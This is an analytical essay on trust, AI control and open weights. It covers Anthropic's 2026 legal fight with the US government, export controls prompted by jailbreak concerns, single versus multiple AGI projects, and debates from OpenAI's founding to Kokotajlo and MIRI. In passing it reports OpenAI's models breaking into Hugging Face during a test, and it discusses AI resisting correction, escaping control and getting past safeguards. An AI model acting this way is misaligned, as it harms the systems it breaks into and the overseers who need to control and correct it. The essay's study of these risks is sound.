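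The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two laws that let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Congress passed the older one in 2010 out of concern about attacks on military networks, and it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the draft contract. In the following weeks government agencies began using Mythos, Anthropic's new hacking model.

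Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had first claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, nobody disputed that the company had no access to models once the department was running them, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Lin found that "trust" was the only remaining factor unique to Anthropic. The government argued that it could not trust a company that had criticised it in the press. Lin held that this was unlawful retaliation for speech, set aside the designation under the older law, and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

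A month later, a different court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The newer law, from 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic may have had "noble intentions" but held that its motives were irrelevant. Anthropic could not access models already in use, but the department would need new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority also took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model could shut down during a military operation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deception. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic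 as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Lin asked whether the government had grounds to expect sabotage, while the majority asked what Anthropic was able to do. Citizens can sensibly ask the majority's question about any powerful institution, including the department. Even someone sure that Hegseth means well might worry about what a later secretary could do with an unrestricted Claude.

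On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) reports that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings before. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing. The department was already about to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers in September, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all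 classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

People who trust the state more than companies can accept much of Lin's criticism and still support the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer agrees that courts should review claims about national security and that companies may criticise the government or turn down its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that operations depend on. This is a strong argument for changing suppliers, which Lin said the department was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with, but it gives little reason to forbid a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

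The episode also shows how little one developer's refusal can achieve. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department around the time Anthropic lost its contracts. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 80% chance of refusing an abusive request. The chance that all five refuse is only 33%, so the government will probably find one that agrees. A sole developer would have an 80% chance of refusing, but it would also have much more power over the government.

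Open weights would have removed even this modest check, because the department could have trained its own copy of Claude not to refuse. If Ines, who distrusts the government, had asked for open weights, she would have been asking the company to give up its power to refuse.

### The cut-off of foreign nationals

The government complained in February that Anthropic restricted Claude too much, and in June that the restrictions on Fable 5 were too weak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards for general use. The government feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get around the safeguards that limit tasks such as finding flaws in software. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

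On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied both inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular AI model. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) explains that Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because the order covered so many people.

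Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal, and a foreign engineer at Anthropic was an unlikely attacker. The order could still have reduced misuse by reducing the number of users. If a fifth of the users were American and nationality made no difference to the danger, cutting off everyone else would remove four-fifths of the risk. But it would also treat every foreigner as a suspect, which a government can justify more easily to its own voters than to anyone else. The administration also feared that Chinese and Russian military and intelligence agencies would use such models, but those agencies are among the users most able to hide their nationality or find another model.

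The government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and then lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports three commitments that Anthropic gave in return:

- It would look for security risks and deal with them.
- It would cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
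- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Anthropic also announced it would give federal officials new models to test before release, and would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the department could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

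Tom might welcome most of this, because government testers could find weaknesses that the company had missed. But the possibility of renewed controls also gives officials influence that has little to do with jailbreaks. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong reasons not to annoy a government that could stop it selling its best product. A future administration could use the threat of renewed controls to demand the surveillance Anthropic had refused in February. Nothing in the June events shows that anyone tried this, but someone who trusts Anthropic and distrusts the government can't assume the company will stay independent.

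The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI did. Some European lawmakers called the American power to turn models off a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. Their complaint doesn't depend on the company's or the president's motives, because a German hospital that relied on Fable would have lost it in June even if both had acted in good faith.

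### One government-backed project or several

Putting all AI developers into one national project may seem a small step if a government can already order them to turn their models off. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for such a project in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. The case was partly a prediction, because Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running some form of national project by 2027 or 2028, though it might look more like defence contracting than outright nationalisation.

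Aschenbrenner first argued that a start-up cannot protect its models from Chinese intelligence without the state's help, and that a stolen model would wipe out the American lead. The lead matters for safety because a country that is well ahead can slow down when a model behaves strangely, while one that is only weeks ahead may not dare to. Aschenbrenner also thought it reckless to let a chief executive command AI more powerful than any army, because a company may have only a board of directors, while governments have elections, courts and a military chain of command that have survived for centuries.

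That December, Hadshar and Davidson examined the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, published by Forethought, the research organisation where both work. They used "single project" to mean that only one organisation would do the main training of the most capable models. Government rules for several private developers don't meet this definition, so a person can support strict licensing and still oppose a single project.

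They doubted that merging the developers would do much to slow the race. It would end the competition between American companies, but a huge government project might alarm China into trying harder. They were also unsure whether it would improve security. One project would leave fewer places to defend, and the state could spend more on protecting them, but its importance would attract more determined spies. They were more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Rival developers can expose one another's misconduct, offer jobs to people who resign in protest, and build AI good enough to detect another company's secret loyalties. Mainly for this reason, they leaned tentatively against a single project, but they thought it more important to make either arrangement safe.

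More projects are not always better, because each additional developer is another possible source of leaks and another competitor who might cut corners. In later discussion, Forethought's side still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also better than six.

The events of 2026 support some of Aschenbrenner's distrust of companies. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, which suggests that a leading developer could not reliably contain its own experiments. The dispute over Claude is less clear evidence for his confidence in American institutions. A judge overruled the president, but the ruling came six months after the ban, and another court let a similar designation stand.

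Anthropic could sue because it was a separate company with its own money, customers and reputation. In a single national project, the same objection to mass surveillance would have come from an employee, who could have complained, resigned or leaked documents. But the government would not have needed to negotiate a contract with that employee. A national project might therefore weaken the checks that make its supporters trust the government. Barnett and Scher's ratings are consistent with this, since they gave a single US project a low risk of misuse but a high risk of harmful lock-in.

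Someone could still favour a single project if they thought theft by China much more likely than abuse at home. The disagreement would then be over which government to fear. Even Hadshar and Davidson were unsure how a single project would affect racing and security, so such a person need not trust Washington more than they do, and may only expect its security against theft to be better.

### Dean Ball's insurance policy

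Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI action plan, fears state control of AI more than almost anything else in this debate. In March 2026, Ball joined a legal brief in support of Anthropic and told Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, that nationalising the leading developers could be among the most tyrannical things ever to happen in the United States. Ball thought this unlikely, partly because American institutions are too chaotic to carry out their worst ideas.

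In the same conversation, Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, Ball called open weights an "insurance policy". People will depend on AI to speak, work and challenge those in power, so governments will want to control it for good reasons and bad ones. A company that sells access to a model has customers and contracts, which a government can regulate. Ball mentioned the fear in other countries that a US president angry with Brazil might turn off Brazilian public services that rely on American AI. Three months later, the Fable controls made this look much more plausible. A ministry with its own copy of an open model would have kept access to it under those controls.

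By July, Ball was OpenAI's director of strategic futures and sounded like an opponent of open models. BuzzMachine's *AI Communism* quotes his warning that one probable outcome of a world dominated by open weights is "full AI communism", in which the state would provide AI as public infrastructure, much as it provides roads. Ball called this a "dystopian hellscape".

The two statements are compatible. Ball can want open models to exist in case the government takes over the closed ones, without wanting them to replace the closed ones in ordinary times. He also fears the government in both statements. In March he feared a government seizing private developers, and in July he feared a government becoming the only organisation willing to pay for AI once nobody can make money from it.

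Ball had already said most of this in March. He used the phrase "socialist outcome" for a future in which a global consortium builds open models, and he agreed with Lambert that a world of interchangeable, cheap models would be bleak. So his new job can't fully explain the July warning. But his emphasis did change in a way that suits OpenAI, which makes its money from closed models.

If open models are far behind the best closed ones, they will be a poor insurance policy for someone who loses access to the closed models. But if they are nearly as good and much cheaper, customers will switch to them before any emergency, and closed developers will lose the income that pays for the next model. Ball therefore needs open models to stay somewhere in between. In July, he judged that the Chinese open model Kimi was about as good at coding as the best public models from the start of the year, so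 the gap may already be small enough to cause the loss of income he worries about.

In March, Ball suggested that sovereign wealth funds and public pension funds could pay for the insurance. Their money is mostly government money, which conflicts with the aim of protecting people from governments, though less so if many countries contributed and none of them could withdraw the models afterwards. He was also interested in a market where anyone could buy computing power as they buy electricity, which would make it easier to produce AI without trillions of dollars.

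The step from free models to state provision is the weakest part of Ball's July argument. He compared open models to Linux, a free operating system, but Linux did not lead to government-run computing. Companies pay for its development because they earn money from the servers, phones and services that use it. Nvidia has a similar motive for supporting open models. Lambert objects that no company has ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make. If the most capable models become that expensive, Ball may be right that only states would pay for free ones. But private companies could keep publishing models that are good enough for most people if those models stay much cheaper.

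Ball's disagreement with Ines is therefore mainly about economics. Both distrust the government and want open models to exist, but Ball thinks the state would gain power if open models became too successful. A better estimate of what it costs to train a useful model could change his mind without making him trust anyone more.

### Amodei's ranking of the dangers

Amodei has most often explained his fears in terms of governments. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, separates misuse by individuals from misuse by states. It warns of "AI-enabled totalitarianism" and calls for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies as well. Amodei, who heads an AI company, also lists such companies among the possible threats. Lin's order cites the essay as part of the public argument that preceded the designation.

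In July, Amodei ranked two of these dangers in a statement that Anthropic published during the row over Chinese open models. His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build better AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or carry out severe repression. His second concern was attacks by people misusing AI, together with models that might have serious alignment problems.

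Amodei's main fear is concentrated power, yet he wants to stop selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. On the simple account of two camps, he should favor wide access. He considers it irrelevant to this fear whether Chinese companies publish their models, because the most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. Publishing American models would not prevent that, but chip controls might, because they limit what China can build.

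Amodei also wants action against large-scale distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's answers. He accepts that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones despite the chip controls. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to prevent misuse. He opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models, because a ban on legitimate businesses would probably not affect terrorists or hostile armies.

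Amodei did not sign the open letter that Nvidia organised in support of open weights. He agreed that open models strengthen competition, but not that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears the reverse in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a vaccine could take years. He thinks testing should settle such questions model by model. This part of his position depends more on the balance between attack and defence than on trust.

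Some critics accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes the company as alone in defending a business model that OpenAI and Google also depend on. Other critics objected to Anthropic's complaints about distillation, which they regarded as a normal part of AI development. They thought a company that had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books was poorly placed to complain.

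Amodei answered that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models. He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition, but this had never been his goal. His answer addresses the accusation about a ban but leaves the conflict of interest, because limits on chips and distillation would also hold back the Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with Claude. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell China more chips.

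A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its beliefs than its recommendations to others. Anthropic had an agreement with the Department of War worth up to $200 million, and it claims that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. This makes it more believable that its leaders fear some uses of AI by their own government. The evidence is not conclusive, because a public stand on principle can also attract customers and staff. Anthropic has made no comparable sacrifice over chips, so the case for chip controls has to be judged by whether they would work.

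Chip controls carry a risk that Amodei's ranking leaves out. They are meant to keep the United States ahead of its main rival, but Hadshar gave rival countries some of the credit for ending past dictatorships. If the controls worked very well and the American government later turned authoritarian, there may be no other country strong enough to resist it. Amodei would presumably reply that a Chinese lead is more dangerous because China is already authoritarian. A European who had just lost access to Fable might agree about China and still want neither country to get that far ahead.

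The safety tests require a different kind of trust. Amodei wants them to be global, so China's government would have to take part. He thinks it might cooperate against biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten China too. For this, he needs to believe that its leaders want to protect themselves and that somebody could check whether they were keeping to the agreement, but not that they are decent.

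## Why people who agree about alignment still divide

Ines and Tom agree about alignment. Their agreement has hardly mattered so far, because the hacking model does what its user tells it. But suppose they both think a much more capable successor might escape human control. If each then adopted the other's opinion of the developer and the public, would each also adopt the other's conclusion about publishing the successor?

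The founding of OpenAI in December 2015 is fairly close to a real-life version of this test. Its founders and their critics nearly all thought AI might escape control, but they disagreed sharply about whether to make it freely available.

### OpenAI's founders and Dr. Evil

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. In the emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Altman proposed a rival laboratory that would use AI for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest future.

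The journalist Steven Levy interviewed Sam Altman and Elon Musk when OpenAI launched. Alexander (2015), in *Should AI Be Open?*, quotes Altman's promise that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would help Dr. Evil, and Musk said they had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single, vastly more powerful AI that might go wrong or fall into Dr. Evil's hands. His argument holds only if most people are good and defence is not much harder than attack.

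The founders' private plans were less open. The founders trusted themselves, but not Google, to decide what technology everyone else could have. In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and that five people decide how to use it when it was unclear what would be good for the world. He proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires. In November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

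Musk's distrust of Google was also partly about alignment. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that AI "could kill us all". According to Fortune (2026), he traced the whole story of OpenAI to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species. If Musk remembered this correctly, he had reason to think Page would not try hard to keep AI under human control. People can agree about how difficult alignment is but disagree about how much effort a particular developer will put into it.

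### Alexander's case that ownership hardly matters

Alexander thought Altman and Musk were arguing about the wrong danger. He wrote that if Dr. Evil ever managed to use a superhuman AI, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory", because it would mean somebody could control one.

*Should AI Be Open?* opens with a fable about nuclear weapons. In the 1920s, some well-meaning people worry that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a bomb that needs no uranium and that anyone can build from parts of a Model T Ford. Its one flaw is that a small mistake in building it blows up half the planet. They post the instructions to every household in the world, and within a week everybody is dead.

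Alexander then describes a race between two scientists. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could destroy humanity and will test his for as long as necessary. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and because testing takes years, he would win a fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would all join Dr. Good, giving him enough of a lead to finish testing and still win. But if Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral, or anyone else as careless, can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.

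This argument works only if progress is sudden and control is hard. Alexander thought progress might be sudden because it had been before. Evolution took about twenty million years to get from cows with horns to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands more to get to humans with nuclear weapons. He suspected that much of the later improvement came from simple changes such as bigger brains. The birth canal limited how big brains could get, but computers have no such limit. Researchers who could build an AI as clever as a cow might reach human level, and then pass it, by simulating more neurons. That would leave little time between the first useful AI and the point at which nobody controlled any AI.

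He thought control might be hard because computers do what people tell them, which is often not what people meant. When Google Maps directs someone off a cliff, Google quietly fixes the error. But an AI more capable than its makers might understand that they had given it the wrong goal and still resist correction. Tests on a version only as intelligent as a cow would give little assurance about a superhuman one.

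If Alexander was right on both points, giving everyone an AI would not protect people from tyranny, because no one could use an AI to rule them anyway. He accepted that OpenAI's plan made most sense if progress was slow and control easy, but he doubted it was needed even then, because rivals had overtaken Microsoft despite its monopoly and the government could break up a company that grew too strong. A company could escape these checks only if its AI could defeat the American army before the government noticed. Such an AI would have to improve very suddenly, and publishing research is most dangerous when AI improves that way.

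This is a strong objection to a plan for protecting people from Google, but it is weaker when applied to other seizures of power, because Alexander relies on the government to stop an ambitious company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry about heads of state, who already run the government and so would not need to surprise it.

### What rule by Larry Page would cost

Alexander considered that a company might take over in secret. He imagined Page ruling the world with the help of a superhuman AI, and with enough wealth for everyone. He wrote that he would prefer constitutional government, but that this preference "doesn't even weigh on the same scale" as the likely destruction of humanity.

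Trust can still affect that judgment, because how bad Page's rule would be depends on what Page would do with power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing AI research raises the chance of extinction by 10 percentage points if progress is sudden and control is hard, and otherwise lowers the chance of a seizure of power by 5 points. Someone who thinks a seizure would be as bad as extinction should oppose publication only if they put the chance of the sudden, hard case above one in three. For someone who thinks a seizure would be only a tenth as bad, perhaps because they expect a ruler like Page rather than one like Pol Pot, that threshold falls to about 5%.

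Anyone whose estimate was between 5% and 33% would therefore decide based on their opinion of the likely ruler. Above 33%, even a person who expected a ruler like Pol Pot would choose secrecy, unless they thought tyranny was worse than extinction. Alexander's argument is strongest against people in this group, whose choice depends almost entirely on their beliefs about alignment and the speed of progress.

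But secrecy helps only if a careful developer, Alexander's "Dr. Good", is ahead and stays careful, so his argument requires some trust in at least one developer. He was not sure any developer deserved that trust. People in the field had told him that competition was heating up, and he wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate attempt by a Dr. Good to get ahead of several Dr. Amorals.

### From Hassabis to Musk

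Two weeks after Alexander published his essay, Hassabis emailed it to Musk and asked for his counter-arguments. He warned that making AI open source would not magically solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. This advice was also convenient for him, because OpenAI had been set up to beat his laboratory. The first public version of the email hid his name, but the trial exhibit that Internal Tech Emails (2026) published shows that he sent it.

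Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever argued that if progress was sudden and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" who had enough computers. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being.

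Nothing in this exchange suggests that Sutskever or Musk had come to trust DeepMind. They could accept Alexander's point about publication and still act on their distrust by trying to build AI first. OpenAI's early openness is also poor evidence of faith in the public, since the policy was partly a way to hire people.

Musk's colleagues soon distrusted him for the same reason he distrusted Hassabis. In 2017 they were planning to turn OpenAI into a company, and Musk wanted to run it. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email that Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, sent on 20 September. They agreed with Musk that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and concluded that it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you [Musk] could become a dictator if you chose to".

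They did not accuse Musk of planning this. He had told them that he did not want to control the final AGI. But he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he admitted he hated the job. They feared he would keep control despite his intentions. Musk had apparently argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was close to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual in it, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on resignations to restrain a developer.

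In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman said they could not understand why Altman cared so much about the title of chief executive, and they asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay.

OpenAI now says it rejected Musk's terms because he demanded unilateral control. Altman testified in May 2026 that the co-founders had felt no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). This account helped OpenAI's case in court, but the concern was real at the time. In August 2017, Musk's associate Shivon Zilis sent him notes of a conversation with Sutskever and Brockman, whose one non-negotiable demand seemed to be an "ironclad agreement" that nobody would have absolute control. OPB's *Jury sides with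 OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle which side was more trustworthy.

Their proposed remedies did not include publishing the technology. In July 2017 Musk read that China planned to lead the world in AI, and warned Brockman that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman agreed and sketched a path from nonprofit to company to "Government project (when: ??)". Aschenbrenner argued for a government project seven years later.

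### How the cost of computers changed the argument

In February 2016 Sutskever thought AI mainly lacked ideas, and that large clusters of computers were useful but less important. By June 2017 he had told Musk that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible.

In a footnote to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Alexander explains that he and others opposed OpenAI's openness because they pictured AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a published model could have been a leading developer. In 2026, people with a published model can use it but lack the computers to build a better one, which he finds less frightening.

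Alexander still fears that AI will take over, and he still thinks nobody knows how to align it. But he is now neutral about open weights, partly because he prefers to wait for a small disaster and partly because he reckons the best closed models stay about six months ahead of the best open ones. If developers manage to align the closed models and the open ones turn out to be dangerous, people will have six months to prepare, with warnings and help from the closed models. If developers can't align the closed models either, the situation is out of control with or without hobbyists using open models.

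Alexander changed his conclusion a good deal while fearing AI as much as before, and nothing in the footnote suggests that he thinks better of the public or worse of Google. His change of mind seems to have depended mainly on the cost of training. He may be a little too reassured, since well-funded groups can retrain published models and distillation can improve weaker ones. Six months would also give much less warning if AI began to speed up AI research.

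The cost of computers also affects who Dr. Amoral is likely to be. In 2015 he might have been anyone with an internet connection and a supercomputer. A decade later he would need billions of dollars, so the people to worry about are mostly executives and heads of government.

### Kokotajlo's change of mind about secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has come to favour openness more, though he is no less afraid of AI. In his 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. If developers are left to themselves, he expects the leaders of a project that reaches AGI to keep it secret for longer while they use it to build better AIs.

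Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the AI was aligned, and a similar number of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The company would have good reason to tell the president early. A president who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, while one who already knew would think the whistleblower a traitor. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned AI that these few people wrongly believe to be aligned. If they actually aligned the AI, they would have more power than anyone in history.

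Kokotajlo used to think that openness would start a race, and that someone careless or aggressive would win it. He now thinks the race is happening anyway, and that secrecy would mostly keep the American public uninformed. China's government would probably find out, just as Stalin knew more about the atomic bomb project than Congress did. Kokotajlo also used to believe that the best protection against bad people with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects that even good people would be tempted to abuse it.

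This is about as close as a real person comes to the swap test. Kokotajlo stayed pessimistic about alignment, lost trust in whoever wins the race, and reached a different conclusion. But he also changed his mind about racing, so his loss of trust doesn't fully explain the shift. His fear of misalignment is itself a reason for openness, because openness could put ten to a thousand times as much brainpower into studying the models and finding their faults. Alexander feared misalignment just as much in 2015 but saw it as a reason against openness.

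Kokotajlo also supports only partial openness, because he does not want terrorists to have the weights. He wants developers to publish what their internal models can do and why they believe them safe, and to let at least ten thousand outside researchers study those models under heavy monitoring. Tom could accept nearly all of this, and Ines would at least know what the company's models could do.

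One critic of the essay argues that publicity would not spread power. Whoever chooses the AI's goals would still hold the power, and if a developer tried to let the public choose them, the president would take over the process. The critic adds that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity. Kokotajlo partly concedes the point about power, since he expects the same small group to keep making the decisions, though with more people watching and criticising. That scrutiny would help more than the critic allows, because it is harder to stage a coup with a capability that everyone knows about.

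### Ngo, Buterin and MIRI

Richard Ngo has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and co-wrote an influential paper on how AI systems might come to seek power. Yet in 2024 he argued that people who expect dangerous AI to come from large companies or governments should basically ignore open source. A group of hackers might conceivably build it first, but Ngo compared planning for this to putting out candles while the house is on fire. His advice depends on where he expects the danger to come from, so someone who trusts governments could follow it too.

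Ngo's distrust of central power is clearer in his comments on safety plans in general. He says people who insist their plan must prevent every possible disaster tend to give it more and more power. He would rather they designed plans that failed in about a fifth of the cases they worry about, or left a fifth of the work to others. Ngo has also noticed that the people he knows with government connections are the most likely to see AI risk as a problem of anarchy. This is only one person's impression, but people may well trust an institution more easily when they have friends in it.

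Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the risk of extinction seriously and also dislikes the idea of any one organisation holding superhuman AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without putting anybody in charge, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. In January 2025 he also suggested an emergency brake, in case milder measures were not enough. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use the brake to stop a rival and carry on alone.

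Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want something much stronger. Under the draft treaty that Scher, Barnett and two colleagues published in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and banned research towards superhuman AI. Inspectors would track AI chips because the countries involved do not trust one another. Nobody would have to trust Washington or Beijing with superhuman AI, since neither would be allowed to build it. But the plan depends on governments enforcing the ban for as long as it takes to make AI safe, without using that authority for other purposes.

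Ngo, Buterin and MIRI all think AI could escape human control, but they could still disagree widely about how likely that is. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, describes the experts as split between those who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2% to 20% and those who put it above 90% (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026).

A treaty that cut the risk of extinction from 95% to 20% would be worth having even if it brought a 70% chance of an equally terrible tyranny. If it cut the risk of extinction only from 10% to 2%, it would be worth having only if it added less than 8 percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Somebody who shared MIRI's fear of AI and Buterin's distrust of governments might therefore still sign the treaty, while somebody with the same distrust but less fear of AI would want to know much more about whether the inspectors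 could be trusted.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 the leading developers split over open weights, and a few days later their employees signed a joint letter. Anthropic published Amodei's partial disagreement with the open-weights letter on 27 July. The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared the next day. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of rival developers had signed it. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures by early August.

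The employees warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that OpenAI had paused its own model training. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the employees' request. Amodei signed it, and so did Dean Ball, despite his fear of state control. Ball wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having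 no plan for one would be negligent.

OpenAI supported both letters and Anthropic only one, so a shared fear of losing control evidently did not produce a shared view of open weights. This is an imperfect swap test, because companies have commercial reasons to support or oppose open models, and the employees who signed are a small, self-selected group. By one tally on the day of publication, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed.

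The signatories may not agree about alignment as much as the letter suggests. One OpenAI employee who signed hopes for a galaxy shared by many superhuman AIs and promises to fight any permanent pause. Another, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Soares complains that the phrase "emerging risks" lets readers think of models that escape from tests, while some signatories mean machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the wording is deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice because it got so many people to sign.

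The request was also easy to support because it left open who would use the tools. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants democratic processes, rather than individual developers, to set the pace. Somebody would still have to decide when AI was improving too fast and make every developer obey, including those that publish their models. A government with that power could stop Anthropic and OpenAI and then exempt its own project. Ines and Tom could both have signed the request in July and started arguing again as soon as anyone built the tools.

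### When alignment is expected to work

People who expect alignment to succeed have more reason to care who controls AI, because they think someone will actually be able to control it. They also disagree among themselves. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that alignment research was going fairly well, partly because researchers can inspect and adjust everything inside an AI system, which they can't do with a human brain.

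Belrose thought a pause would make things worse. Researchers would have to test their ideas on weaker models, and some AI development would move underground or to countries with looser rules. Progress might also be very sudden once the pause ended, which could leave one AI or a handful with immense power. Aschenbrenner also considers alignment solvable, though he thinks it could easily go wrong. But he wants the US government to keep China from getting the most capable models.

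Trust explains some of this difference, since Aschenbrenner is more comfortable than most people with AI under government command. But most of Belrose's reasons are predictions about what a pause would do to research, so she could trust the government completely and still expect a pause to fail. Their conclusions are also not exact opposites, because Belrose was arguing about whether to halt development and Aschenbrenner about who should guard the results.

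| | Resists central control of AI | Wants publication or development restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Fears that AI may well escape control | Musk and Altman in 2015, Ngo, Buterin | Alexander in 2015, MIRI |
| Expects alignment to be manageable | Belrose | Aschenbrenner |

Kokotajlo fits neither column because he wants information about AI shared widely but model weights kept from terrorists. The table omits Hassabis because his email objected to OpenAI's plan without proposing another. The table shows that a person's view of alignment does not determine their view of control, but it can't show how common each combination is, because a few well-chosen people are enough to fill every cell.

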